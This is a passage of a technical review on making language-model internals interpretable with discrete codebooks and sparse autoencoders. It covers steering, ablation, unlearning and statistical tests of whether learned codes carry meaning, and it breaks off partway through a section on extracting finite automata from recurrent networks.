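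To measure the state codes' reliability, Tamkin and colleagues treated each code as a detector for its state and compared it with the best single neuron, whose threshold they set so that it caught the same share of the state's occurrences. The codes were right 97.1% of the time they were active, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. This shows that the codebooks separated features that were spread over many neurons, but not that the features were hard to find, since single neurons are a weak baseline when a layer has more features than neurons. A simple classifier that uses all 128 numbers would be a stronger baseline.

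The model used about 13,900 of its 200,000 available codes, or 7%, based on the sum of the counts that Tamkin and colleagues list for its 20 codebooks. But models that started with fewer codes were less accurate, perhaps because extra codes give activations more starting points to settle on during training.

The codes also control the model's predictions. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active state codes with those of another state, the target, then ran the rest of the model and compared its next-token probabilities with the target's. Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions almost entirely to the target. Swapping the codes that combine a state with a digit made the predictions nearly identical to the target's. Changing the codes in a single MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect, so the model stores the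 state mainly across several MLP blocks.

The 63.7% figure limits what the swaps can establish. They make the model predict as it normally would in the target state, but those predictions are often wrong about the machine, so the codes explain a model that has only partly learned the task. The attention-only model makes almost as many valid transitions as the original, but it has no codebooks in its MLP blocks, where the swaps had the most effect in the other model. The remaining option is to raise k, but researchers would then have to interpret each vector as a combination of codes.

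### Language models

Tamkin and colleagues also trained codebooks into two models of English text. The smaller one has a single layer and 21 million parameters, and they fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The larger is the 410-million-parameter model, from a family called Pythia, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. For the larger model, they compared codebooks with simply using a smaller network:

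| Wikipedia model | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP, 16 groups with k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With k = 8 on the attention heads, the model predicts text about as well as one with less than half its parameters. The codebooks raise its perplexity (e raised to the loss) from the equivalent of about 11 equally likely tokens to about 15. The small model's loss rose less, from 1.57 to 1.66 with attention codebooks, and stayed at 1.57 with an MLP codebook and k = 100.

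In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues describe a more favourable trade-off, reporting that accuracy usually falls by less than 5% even when the codebook cuts the information in an activation by a factor of more than 100. For this model, the fall from 50.5% to 46.7% is less than five percentage points, but it is 7.6% of the original accuracy. The information is also cut only about 11-fold, since a head's 64 numbers at 16 bits each hold 1,024 bits, and eight codes out of 10,000 carry at most 91.

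The codebooks also slow text generation, by 69% for the 410-million-parameter model in a test on one GPU. Using FAISS, a software library for finding similar vectors quickly, reduced the slowdown to 51%.

Many codes in the larger model have recognisable meanings. One is active on months that follow a preposition, another on names that start with "B", and another on units of area. Others are active on tokens near the relevant word instead of on the word itself. In the TinyStories model, a code for fighting can be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring "quarrel", perhaps because the model stores information in one token and retrieves it from another through attention. A researcher who looks only at the tokens where such a code is active could miss its meaning.

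Tamkin and colleagues wrote text-matching rules for a set of codes with simple patterns, such as years that begin with 2, and used the rules to check the codes. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. They note that this test may favour the codes, because they wrote the rules for patterns they had already seen in codes. The test also leaves out codes without a clear pattern. Most codes in the single-layer models had an understandable meaning, but many in the larger model did not. Writing for the Stanford AI Lab, they leave open whether more human effort would make sense of these codes or whether the training method has to improve.

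### Steering with topic codes

To test whether codes control what a model writes about, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that matched topics. They kept codes that were active on more than half the tokens in some passage, since a topic usually lasts for many words. They then read other text in which these codes were active and picked by hand the codes that matched the topic. They switched on the chosen codes at every token of a prompt and the model's continuation, then used word lists to check whether the continuation mentioned the topic.

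They tried two versions of the intervention. One replaces the least similar of the eight active codes in a codebook with the topic code. The other replaces all eight with copies of it. The share of texts that mentioned the topic was:

| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
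| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

For football, the second version changed only 8 of the model's 384 codebooks. In the TinyStories model, replacing one code per codebook was often enough. Mentions of fire rose from 2.5% to 100%, and mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%. Although the code was active from the start, the topic often appeared many words into the text, where it fitted the context. The ICML version also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

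Replacing all eight codes with copies of one code is a strong intervention. A codebook normally adds eight different codes. If these are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √8, or about 2.8, times as long as one code. Eight copies of the same code add up to a vector eight times as long as one code, which the codebook could never output by itself. The number of copies therefore acts as a strength setting, and one advantage of discrete codes is that they avoid such a setting. Only replacing a single code fully keeps this advantage, and doing so had a modest effect on films and songs.

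The scoring is also rough. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition, so a difference of ten percentage points is only four texts. A text counts as being about video games if it contains the word "game", which a text about football could also contain. The scores also don't measure whether the text makes sense, and Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered children's stories as often incoherent. The largest increases are still far too big to be chance, so some hand-picked codes do influence the topic, but the results don't establish how many of the millions of other codes have an equally clear effect.

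### Which network do the codes explain?

The central objection to this method is that the codes describe the altered network, not the original. This matters most to someone who wants to understand a particular existing model, for example to find out why it gave a harmful answer. The codebook version may give a different answer, or the same answer for a different reason. The objection is more serious because codebooks worked much worse when the model's weights were kept fixed, which makes it harder to argue that the codes were already implicit in the original network.

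Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the computation inside transformers "is or can be made sparse" along understandable features. Their experiments support the claim that it can be made sparse. To support the claim that it already is, they would need evidence from the original network, for instance that adding a code's vector to its activations has the same effect as switching the code on in the fine-tuned network.

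One reply is to use the altered network instead of the original, so that the codes describe the system people rely on. Its readability could justify the drawbacks for a task where mistakes are serious and a small model is good enough. An organisation might accept the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model, at about half the speed, if it could see and edit the information the model uses.

But this reply holds only if the altered network is readable, and so far it is only partly readable. Many codes remain unexplained, and the Wikipedia model used for steering has codebooks only on its attention heads, so someone who read every code would still miss what its MLP blocks contribute. The case for the method therefore depends on whether later designs can close these gaps with acceptable trade-offs.

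### Closing the gap in the residual stream

Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) quantised the residual stream itself in *CodeUnlearn*. They trained T5-small, a model with an encoder that reads a sentence and a decoder that writes the output, to translate English books into French. They placed a single codebook with 25,000 codes in the encoder's third layer, after the attention output joins the residual stream, so everything that continues through the encoder has to pass through the codes. They argue that a single codebook is also easier to interpret than one per head, because it is hard to trace what each of many codebooks contributes to their combined output. Performance dropped significantly with one active code, so they used eight.

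The researchers tried to make the model forget a topic by deleting its codes. To select these codes automatically, they took 500 sentences containing a word such as "love" and made copies with an unrelated word in its place. They then deleted the codes that were significantly more frequent in the originals. For "love", this removed 207 codes, or 0.8% of the codebook.

Wu and colleagues measured the damage as a share of what the model had gained from training on translation. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation, sentences about love lost 113% of the gain, leaving the model worse on them than before this training. Other sentences lost 38%. The losses were 72% and 10% for "captain" but 145% and 88% for "wish", so the deletion wasn't always precise. When the codes for the name "Julien" were deleted, the model replaced it with other words, including "M. Rochester". A codebook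 always selects the most similar codes that remain, so other codes take the place of the deleted ones.

### Building readable networks from the start

Later projects train larger models with a bottleneck from the start, so there is no original network that the codes could fail to match. But most of these models are not strictly discrete, because their active features can have real-valued strengths.

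Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models with up to 24 layers. In all but the last two layers, the models keep only the 64 largest values of the layer's output and set the rest to zero, which lets a feature keep the same position from layer to layer. The researchers traced a feature related to "work" through the whole network and used it to steer the text towards that subject. In the largest models, with 2,048 numbers per activation, the restriction raised perplexity on held-out text by 25%, from 9.33 to 11.63.

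Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the restriction doesn't harm performance much, but some of their results contradict this. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 64% to 33%. Most of these questions have four options, so 33% is not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

The codebooks are the main obstacle to larger models. A learned codebook in every layer uses a lot of memory, and comparing each activation with every code takes time. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) avoid storing the codes by calculating them from their index numbers. They write the index in binary and assign a subset of its bits to each coordinate of the code vector. The coordinate is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative if the number is odd. For example,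 index 6 is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first two bits is positive because both are ones, and a coordinate that depends only on the first bit is negative.

With suitable subsets, this rule can generate about 4.2 million directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, with no two having a cosine above about 0.04 in absolute value. The directions have no meaning at first and training never changes them, so the network has to learn to use them. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will lead to interpretable features if the network can use only a few at a time.

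To save time, the model also searches the directions in two or three levels, examining only those connected to the best candidates from the level before. Mack and colleagues put such a bottleneck before every MLP block in models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the training time per token with that of an ordinary model and of one with a learned codebook in every layer, similar to Tamkin and colleagues' design:

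| Model | Calculated directions | Learned codebooks |
|---|---|---|
| 200M, two levels | 1.5 times as long | 4.6 times |
| 200M, three levels | 2.1 times | 16.4 times |
| 1.3B, two levels | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.3B, three levels | 1.6 times | ran out of memory |

The larger drawback is that these models learn more slowly. The two-level models needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as ordinary models trained on 2 to 3 billion. Multiplying the extra tokens by the extra time per token gives about 8 times the ordinary training time for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 times for the smaller one. Mack and colleagues describe this as a middle ground between training SAEs on a finished model and training a model in which most weights are zero. Others have estimated that the latter takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training.

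In return, changing a model's answer took fewer feature edits in all three tasks tested than it did with SAEs on ordinary models. However, automatically generated descriptions fit the features less well than they fit SAE features. A feature's strength can also carry information, and attention still reads the unrestricted residual stream.

The largest project defines its concepts in advance. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They compiled over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, labeled more than a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained the model to express its final activation partly through these concepts. The part that handles concepts makes up 4% of the parameters. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models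 trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Madsen and colleagues also trained series of smaller models and found that adding concepts reduced performance by a small, roughly constant amount as the models grew. This is the strongest evidence so far that making a model readable need not hurt its performance more at larger scales, but the restriction is milder than a codebook in every layer. The concepts sit between the last layer and the output, so they show what goes into a prediction, but the layers that compute them are ordinary ones. The model also has a channel for information that the labeled concepts don't cover.

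### Discrete codes as an aid to performance

Some researchers use discrete codes to make models more capable. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) presents ConceptLM, which averages the activations of several neighbouring tokens into a "concept", splits it into segments, and gives each segment its own codebook. The model learns to predict the codes of the next concept as well as the next token. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar model whose predicted concept is a weighted mixture of codebook entries. It therefore passes on continuous information even though the codebook is finite, and doesn't automatically give a researcher a list of on-or-off codes to read.

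A stricter bottleneck can help when a network has to repeat the same operation many times. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer to solve networks of linked arithmetic problems by applying the same layers repeatedly. Between rounds, the model converts its activations to discrete states, which keeps their format the same however many rounds it runs. The method also trains the model on the intermediate steps, includes a way to correct errors, and uses more rounds for larger problems. After training on problems with at most 32 values, the model solved problems several times larger without error.

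## Testing whether the codes mean anything

Any clustering or training run produces codes, meaningful or not, and people can find a common theme in many groups of words or images. A label such as "months" is therefore only a hypothesis about a code. Observing when the code is on gives weak evidence for the label, and the evidence is stronger if changing the code also changes the network's behaviour in the way expected from the label.

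### Six tests, roughly from weakest to strongest

| Test | What a good result supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading examples that trigger the code | The label is worth testing | The theme fits only the examples someone looked at |
| Precision and recall against a rule | The code is on where the rule applies, and rarely elsewhere | The network ignores the code |
| Agreement with known labels | The codebook as a whole carries information about the labels | Single codes stand for something narrower or broader than a label |
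| Ratings by people or language models | A description predicts where the code is on | A random code would score as well |
| Ablation | The network uses what the researcher removed | Any change of the same size would do the same damage |
| Swapping or steering | The code controls the behaviour that its label names | The effect appears only at unnatural strengths or in a few contexts |

This order is rough, since a good set of human labels can be better evidence than a language model's ratings, and a careless steering test can be weaker evidence than either.

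Precision is the share of a code's occurrences that fit a rule, and recall is the share of the rule's cases where the code is on. Suppose a code is on for 200 tokens, 150 of which are names of months, in a text with 600 such names. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 25%. If months make up 1% of all tokens, 75% is far above chance, so the code is clearly related to months. But three quarters of the month names have other codes, so "the month code" would be a misleading name. The test is also too easy if researchers use the same examples to write the rule and to score it, a problem that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of codes with neurons.

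Ratings can cover concepts that no one has a rule for. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure. They gave a language model up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated each SAE feature and asked for a short description of the feature. Another copy of the model used only this description to judge which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would score 50%.

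A description can score well on this balanced test and still produce many false alarms. Suppose it fits every text that activates a feature and 10% of those that don't, so it scores 95%. But if only one text in 1,000 activates the feature, about 99% of the texts that fit the description don't activate the feature.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a code, but the network may use a code even if removing it does no damage, because other codes may take its place. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found three features in the language model Qwen3-1.7B that can take one another's place. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated answers intact, but suppressing all three filled recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholder text.

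A label can accurately describe when a feature is active without predicting the effect of steering with it. One of the same three features was active when the model pointed out that it was only an AI, which it normally did in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature should have kept this rate high, but at the highest setting the rate fell to zero. At half that setting, the model tended to answer like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

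A good swap also leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark, which transfers feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A clean edit of the country makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

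### How agreement scores can mislead

The purity of a codebook is the share of examples whose label is the most common one in their code. Suppose six moments of speech consist of three "s" sounds and three "a" sounds. Code 1 contains s, s and a, and code 2 contains s, a and a. Four of the six examples have their code's most common label, so the purity is 67%. This is the lowest possible score for two codes with three examples each, and random divisions average 70%. With six codes, one for each example, purity is 100% even though the codes don't group any examples together.

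Mutual information measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the label. If y is the label, z is the code and H is entropy, it is

I(y; z) = H(y) − H(y | z)

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the code is known. Calculating it takes only a table of how often each code occurs with each label, as *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) explains, and it can detect nonlinear relationships.

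Normalized mutual information puts mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. One version divides it by H(y), which is 1 bit in the example. Within each code, the labels are split two to one, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty, so the score is only 0.08. The 67% figure made the codes look better than they are. With the six useless codes, though, no uncertainty remains and the score is 1. Another version divides by the average of H(y) and H(z), which penalises large codebooks, but it still gives these six codes 0.56, which is far too high.

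Testing the codes on held-out examples reveals the problem. Each of the six codes keeps the label of its one example, and each new sound gets the label of the nearest code. If the codes have nothing to do with the sounds, about half of the new labels will be wrong. The held-out examples should come from different recordings or documents, since neighbouring moments of one recording are nearly identical.

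The score also needs a chance baseline, because even random labels share some information with the codes in a finite sample. For K codes, L labels and N independent examples, they share about (K − 1)(L − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits on average. With 100 codes, 40 labels and 10,000 examples, that is 0.28 bits. If the labels are equally common, their entropy is 5.3 bits, so meaningless codes would score about 0.28 / 5.3, or 0.05. With 100,000 examples, they would score about 0.005. A researcher can estimate the baseline directly by shuffling the labels and recalculating the score.

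Even genuine scores usually rise with the number of codes. *Learning Dependencies of Discrete Speech Representations with Neural Hidden Markov Models* (Yeh and Tang, 2022) reports that one method's agreement with speech sounds rose from 18.6% with five codes to 34.6% with 100. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only when their codebooks are the same size.

### Speech: a case with a good answer key

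Speech is a useful test because linguists already have a list of the sounds that codes might represent. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on recordings without transcripts. The model produces one activation for each 20-millisecond frame of audio and learns by predicting the cluster labels of frames hidden from it during training.

In the first round, the labels came from running k-means on MFCCs, a standard summary of a sound's frequencies. In the second round, they came from running k-means on the first network's hidden activations. For the answer key, Hsu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to mark which phoneme each frame belongs to. They fitted the clusters on training recordings and scored them on others, using mutual information divided by the entropy of the phonemes:

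| What k-means grouped | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| Layer 6 of the first network | 0.575 | 0.686 |

The first network learned only to predict MFCC clusters, yet its activations carry more than twice as much information about phonemes as the MFCCs do. Layer 9 of the second network scored 0.704 with 500 clusters. Units from a recogniser trained on transcribed speech scored 0.809, but there were 8,976 of them, and using more units tends to raise the score.

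Hsu and colleagues also reported purity in both directions. For MFCCs, going from 100 to 500 clusters made the clusters slightly purer overall, raising the share of frames whose phoneme was the most common in their cluster from 33.5% to 35.6%. It also spread phonemes over many more clusters, so the share of frames whose cluster was the most common for their phoneme fell from 9.9% to 3.1%.

A later study, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023), concludes that the codes match events smaller than a phoneme rather than whole phonemes. On average, vowels were spread over more codes than consonants, which reflects how much the pronunciation of vowels varies. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) found that codes from another speech model, WavLM, do specialise in particular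 phonemes but also group similar-sounding ones.

*Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) studied Mimi, a neural network that compresses audio into codes, and found that each phoneme used the equivalent of about six codes, compared with 82 for random assignment. But for 14 of the 15 phonemes shared by its test sentences, the mix of codes differed significantly from sentence to sentence. Neighbouring sounds affect how people pronounce a phoneme, and the codes seem to vary with the pronunciation. A code that a researcher labels "t" may therefore represent only the way people say "t" between certain vowels.

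The codes may also reflect the speaker. *Content is What Remains* (2026) identified speakers from HuBERT's representations with 93% accuracy. Clustering the representations into codes removes part of this information. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) found that codes agreed much better with phonemes than with speakers or genders. But as the number of codes grew, agreement with speakers and genders kept rising, while agreement with phonemes peaked and then fell.

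### The Crafter study

The most direct negative result for codebooks comes from *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested whether codes correspond to objects in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will change. The agent in this study, IRIS, converts each game image into a set of codes from a 512-entry codebook. A decoder rebuilds the image from these codes, and a transformer uses them to learn how the game works, so the codes are part of the agent's own computation.

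After training the agent, Eaton and colleagues recorded 127,434 steps from 714 episodes of play. They used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from gradients which parts of an image matter, to make a heatmap for every code in every image. They discarded the heatmaps that were completely blank, about 90% of the total, which left 205,231 heatmaps covering 477 of the codes.

They then cropped each image to its highlighted regions and passed the crops through ResNet50, a classifier trained on photographs, to turn each crop into a vector. A code's consistency is the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and their mean. If a code always stands for water, its crops should be more alike than crops chosen at random.

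Most codes scored barely higher than random crops. A few did better, including codes for stone, grass, water and the numbers that show what the agent is carrying, but even the best had exceptions. Eaton and colleagues also plotted the crops of the ten most consistent codes with at least 500 crops each. Only a few of these codes formed clear clusters, and some formed several, which suggests those codes had several meanings each.

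Objects might instead correspond to combinations of codes, so the researchers looked for pairs that often occurred together. For the strongest pair, the number of joint occurrences was 18% of the average of the two codes' individual counts. The crops for this pair were very consistent, but they all came from a single episode, in which successive images look alike. Each of the two strongest pairs appeared in only about 0.1% of the images.

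Eaton and colleagues conclude that the codes are inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique. Training rewards the codes only for jointly rebuilding the whole image, so several codes can share an object, or one code can cover several objects. The encoder also has enough layers for every code to depend on the entire image, so a code need not describe what is at its own position. The evidence for inconsistency is stronger than the evidence against uniqueness, because Eaton and colleagues didn't measure how often two codes mean the same thing.

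These measurements are open to question. A method that returns a blank heatmap nine times out of ten may be failing to detect what the codes respond to. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may be poor at comparing small patches of a pixelated game. The study also has no positive control, such as a set of crops that all show water, so we don't know how high a perfectly consistent code would score. Since the game's software determines what is at every position, researchers could instead measure the mutual information between the codes and these objects.

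Another reply is that the study didn't test what the codes do. The decoder draws the image from the codes, so one could replace a code and see how the image changes. A code whose crops vary might still have a consistent effect, perhaps in combination with its position or with several other codes. The study also covers only one agent in one game. Tamkin and colleagues found codes in their state-machine model that passed a swapping test.

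These replies limit the conclusion but don't overturn it. Eaton and colleagues argued against the idea that vector quantization alone makes a network interpretable, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute that idea. A claim that a particular codebook is readable needs evidence from that codebook.

### Repeating the training

A code that reflects the network's structure should reappear when a researcher repeats the training with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for the small language model Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose SAE was larger.

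Features with good descriptions didn't always reappear. One feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a description score of 0.865, but its similarity to its counterpart was only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a less pessimistic result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They used a different model from Paulo and Belrose and compared only decoder directions, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Removing the features that reappeared in nearly every run harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared.

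The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. They changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Different runs may therefore divide the same region into different features, so a claim about the region could be sound even if a claim about one of its features is not.

An SAE can also perform well long before its features are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features closely matched those from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

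Tests on codebooks have been less thorough. Hsu and colleagues ran k-means ten times for each setting, and the standard deviation of the phoneme score was at most 0.012. The score is therefore stable, but two runs can score equally well while grouping frames differently. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) reports perfect consistency for an eight-entry codebook but acknowledges that this was guaranteed because its procedure involved no randomness.

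A proper test would be to train two codebooks with different seeds, apply both to the same held-out activations and measure the mutual information between their codes. This measure ignores how the codes are numbered, so if one run assigns 1, 1, 2, 2 and the other assigns 7, 7, 3, 3, the groupings count as identical. Reconstruction error can't replace this test. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) proves that standard training reports don't reveal whether two codebooks assign the same codes.

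### Comparing with randomness

An untrained network has learned nothing, so a test of learned concepts should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, the descriptions of these SAEs' features scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially for the larger models.

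This is probably because a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so its SAE can find features for single words, such as "trainers" or "papers", which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random models. The variety of tokens that activate a feature rose in later layers only in the trained models. Evidence that a feature represents an abstract concept should therefore show that it activates on many different words that express the concept.

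This control is easy to apply to a codebook by training a second one on a copy of the network with random weights and comparing their scores. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) includes a randomly initialised HuBERT, but it probes the activation vectors instead of codes.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on description scores (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on finding a single feature that identifies a concept (0.69 compared with 0.72), and they scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72. Their directions weren't entirely random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each one turn by up to about 37 degrees. When the random directions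 were completely fixed, RAVEL scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

Another test of SAEs used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. The same test could be run on a codebook, and would need only artificial activations built from a known list of codes.

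For ablation and steering, the natural comparison is a random direction that changes the activation by the same amount. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed their three features together, 7 of 72 texts contained placeholder patterns. Random directions with a similar overall effect on the activation's length and angle produced such patterns in 6 of 2,400 texts. The damage therefore depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. But the random directions still reduced the variety of words by about a third.

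Yu and colleagues ran a version of this control on clusters, comparing LACOAT's concept vectors with random vectors of equal length. For codebooks, swapping in a randomly chosen code would be a better comparison, because the network or the decoder has learned to use that code's vector.

### New inputs and simple alternatives

A code may fit its label only on the kind of data that produced it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE features and tested them on altered inputs, such as translated sentences or text with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. For instance, a feature that responds to an English phrase may not respond to its translation.

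Researchers have run this control on speech codes, with mixed results. *DC-Spin* (2024) altered recordings and measured how much their code sequences changed, as a percentage of edits. For k-means codes from HuBERT, the changes were:

| Alteration | 50 codes | 500 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 29.7% | 36.5% |
| Reverberation | 28.3% | 39.7% |
| Different speed | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Different pitch | 44.3% | 58.9% |

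None of these alterations changes the words, so a large part of each code sequence reflects something other than the words. Finer codes are less stable. Training can reduce the problem. With 100 codes, DC-Spin's own method lowered the effect of reverberation from 30.4% to 7.5%. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) reports about half as many code changes under noise as its baselines.

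Finally, a simple alternative may work as well. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They also tried small samples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where readable features might help. Adding SAE probes to the standard methods did not consistently improve results in any of these conditions.

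This result is more about whether the codes are useful than whether they mean anything, because a code found without labels can represent a real concept and still detect it less accurately than a probe trained to do so. A baseline is more informative when it has the same advantages as the codes. HuBERT's clusters passed such a test against the same number of MFCC clusters, but most of the Crafter codes failed one against random crops.

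### A checklist for judging a claim

Suppose someone claims that code 417 stands for legal language. These questions help to judge the claim:

1. **What did they look at?** A random sample of the code's occurrences is better than a few chosen examples.
2. **What are its precision and recall?** Look for legal text without the code as well as text with the code that isn't legal.
3. **Did they score it on new documents?** The examples that suggested the label shouldn't also confirm it.
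4. **What would chance give?** Compare the score with shuffled labels and with a codebook of the same size.
5. **Does the code reappear with other seeds?** If not, check whether a group of codes covers the same cases.
6. **Does an untrained network give a similar code?** If so, the code may reflect particular words instead of a learned concept.
7. **Does it work on other kinds of text?** Try contracts from another country, a translation, and a legal text without the usual vocabulary.
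8. **What happens without it?** Compare the damage with that from removing a random code or an equally large random direction.
9. **What happens when they switch it on?** The output should become legal in style, stay coherent and otherwise change little.
10. **Does a simpler method do as well?** Try a single neuron, a word list and a probe on the original activations.

A claim that the code can find legal documents needs good answers to questions 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10. A claim that the network uses the code to represent legal language also needs good answers to 8 and 9.

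## Modelling how codes follow one another over time

If a network processes a text or recording step by step and each step gets one code, the result is a string such as AAABBAABBB. The simplest model of such a string is a Markov chain, which researchers fit by counting how often each code follows each other code. In this string, A is followed by A three times and by B twice, while B is followed by B three times and by A once. Dividing by the totals gives the transition probabilities:

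| Current code | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under this table, a run of A lasts 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps on average. Multiplying the probabilities along a new string shows how likely the string is, so a chain fitted to normal runs of a network could be used to flag unusual ones. But with 1,000 codes the table has a million entries, and most transitions may never occur in the sample. A single zero would give a whole string zero probability, so researchers usually add a small constant to every count.

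The chain also ignores everything before the current code. Suppose code X marks commas, and the code before X always appears again after it, as in A X A and B X B. If both patterns are equally common, the table gives A and B equal chances after X, even though the code before X determines which one follows. To check for this, a researcher can predict held-out codes from the current code alone, then from the current code and the one before it. If the second method is clearly better, the codes don't form a Markov chain.

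### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that the Markov chain runs over states that no one observes directly. At each step, the current state produces an output at random and the chain then moves to its next state. The model needs a starting probability π for each state, a transition probability T for each pair of states, and a probability E of each output in each state. The joint probability of hidden states z₁ to zₙ and outputs x₁ to xₙ is:

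P(z, x) = π(z₁)E(z₁, x₁) × T(z₁, z₂)E(z₂, x₂) × … × T(zₙ₋₁, zₙ)E(zₙ, xₙ)

Researchers can fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) to the codes to look for broader states behind them, or fit it to the activations and use the HMM's hidden states as the codes. The second approach is a form of clustering in which each activation's code also depends on the activations before and after it.

As an example of the first way, suppose a novel alternates between narration and dialogue. Each has a 95% chance of continuing at the next step. Narration produces code a 80% of the time and code b 20% of the time, and dialogue does the reverse. If the passage starts in narration, two explanations of the codes have these joint probabilities:

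| Codes so far | Narration throughout | Dialogue from the third code |
|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.116 | 0.024 |
| a a b b | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| a a b b b | 0.004 | 0.014 |

The first entry is 1 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.2. After one b, continued narration is almost five times as probable as a switch, but after three b's, a switch is more than three times as probable as continued narration. An HMM can therefore detect a lasting change without counting a single odd code as a switch.

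### Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

In a finite automaton, fixed rules instead of probabilities determine each move. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for such rules in networks trained to accept or reject strings of symbols. They divided the output range of each of the network's N state neurons into q equal intervals, which splits the space of activations into q^N cells. They then extracted an automaton in four steps:

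1. Make the cell that contains the network's starting activation the first state.
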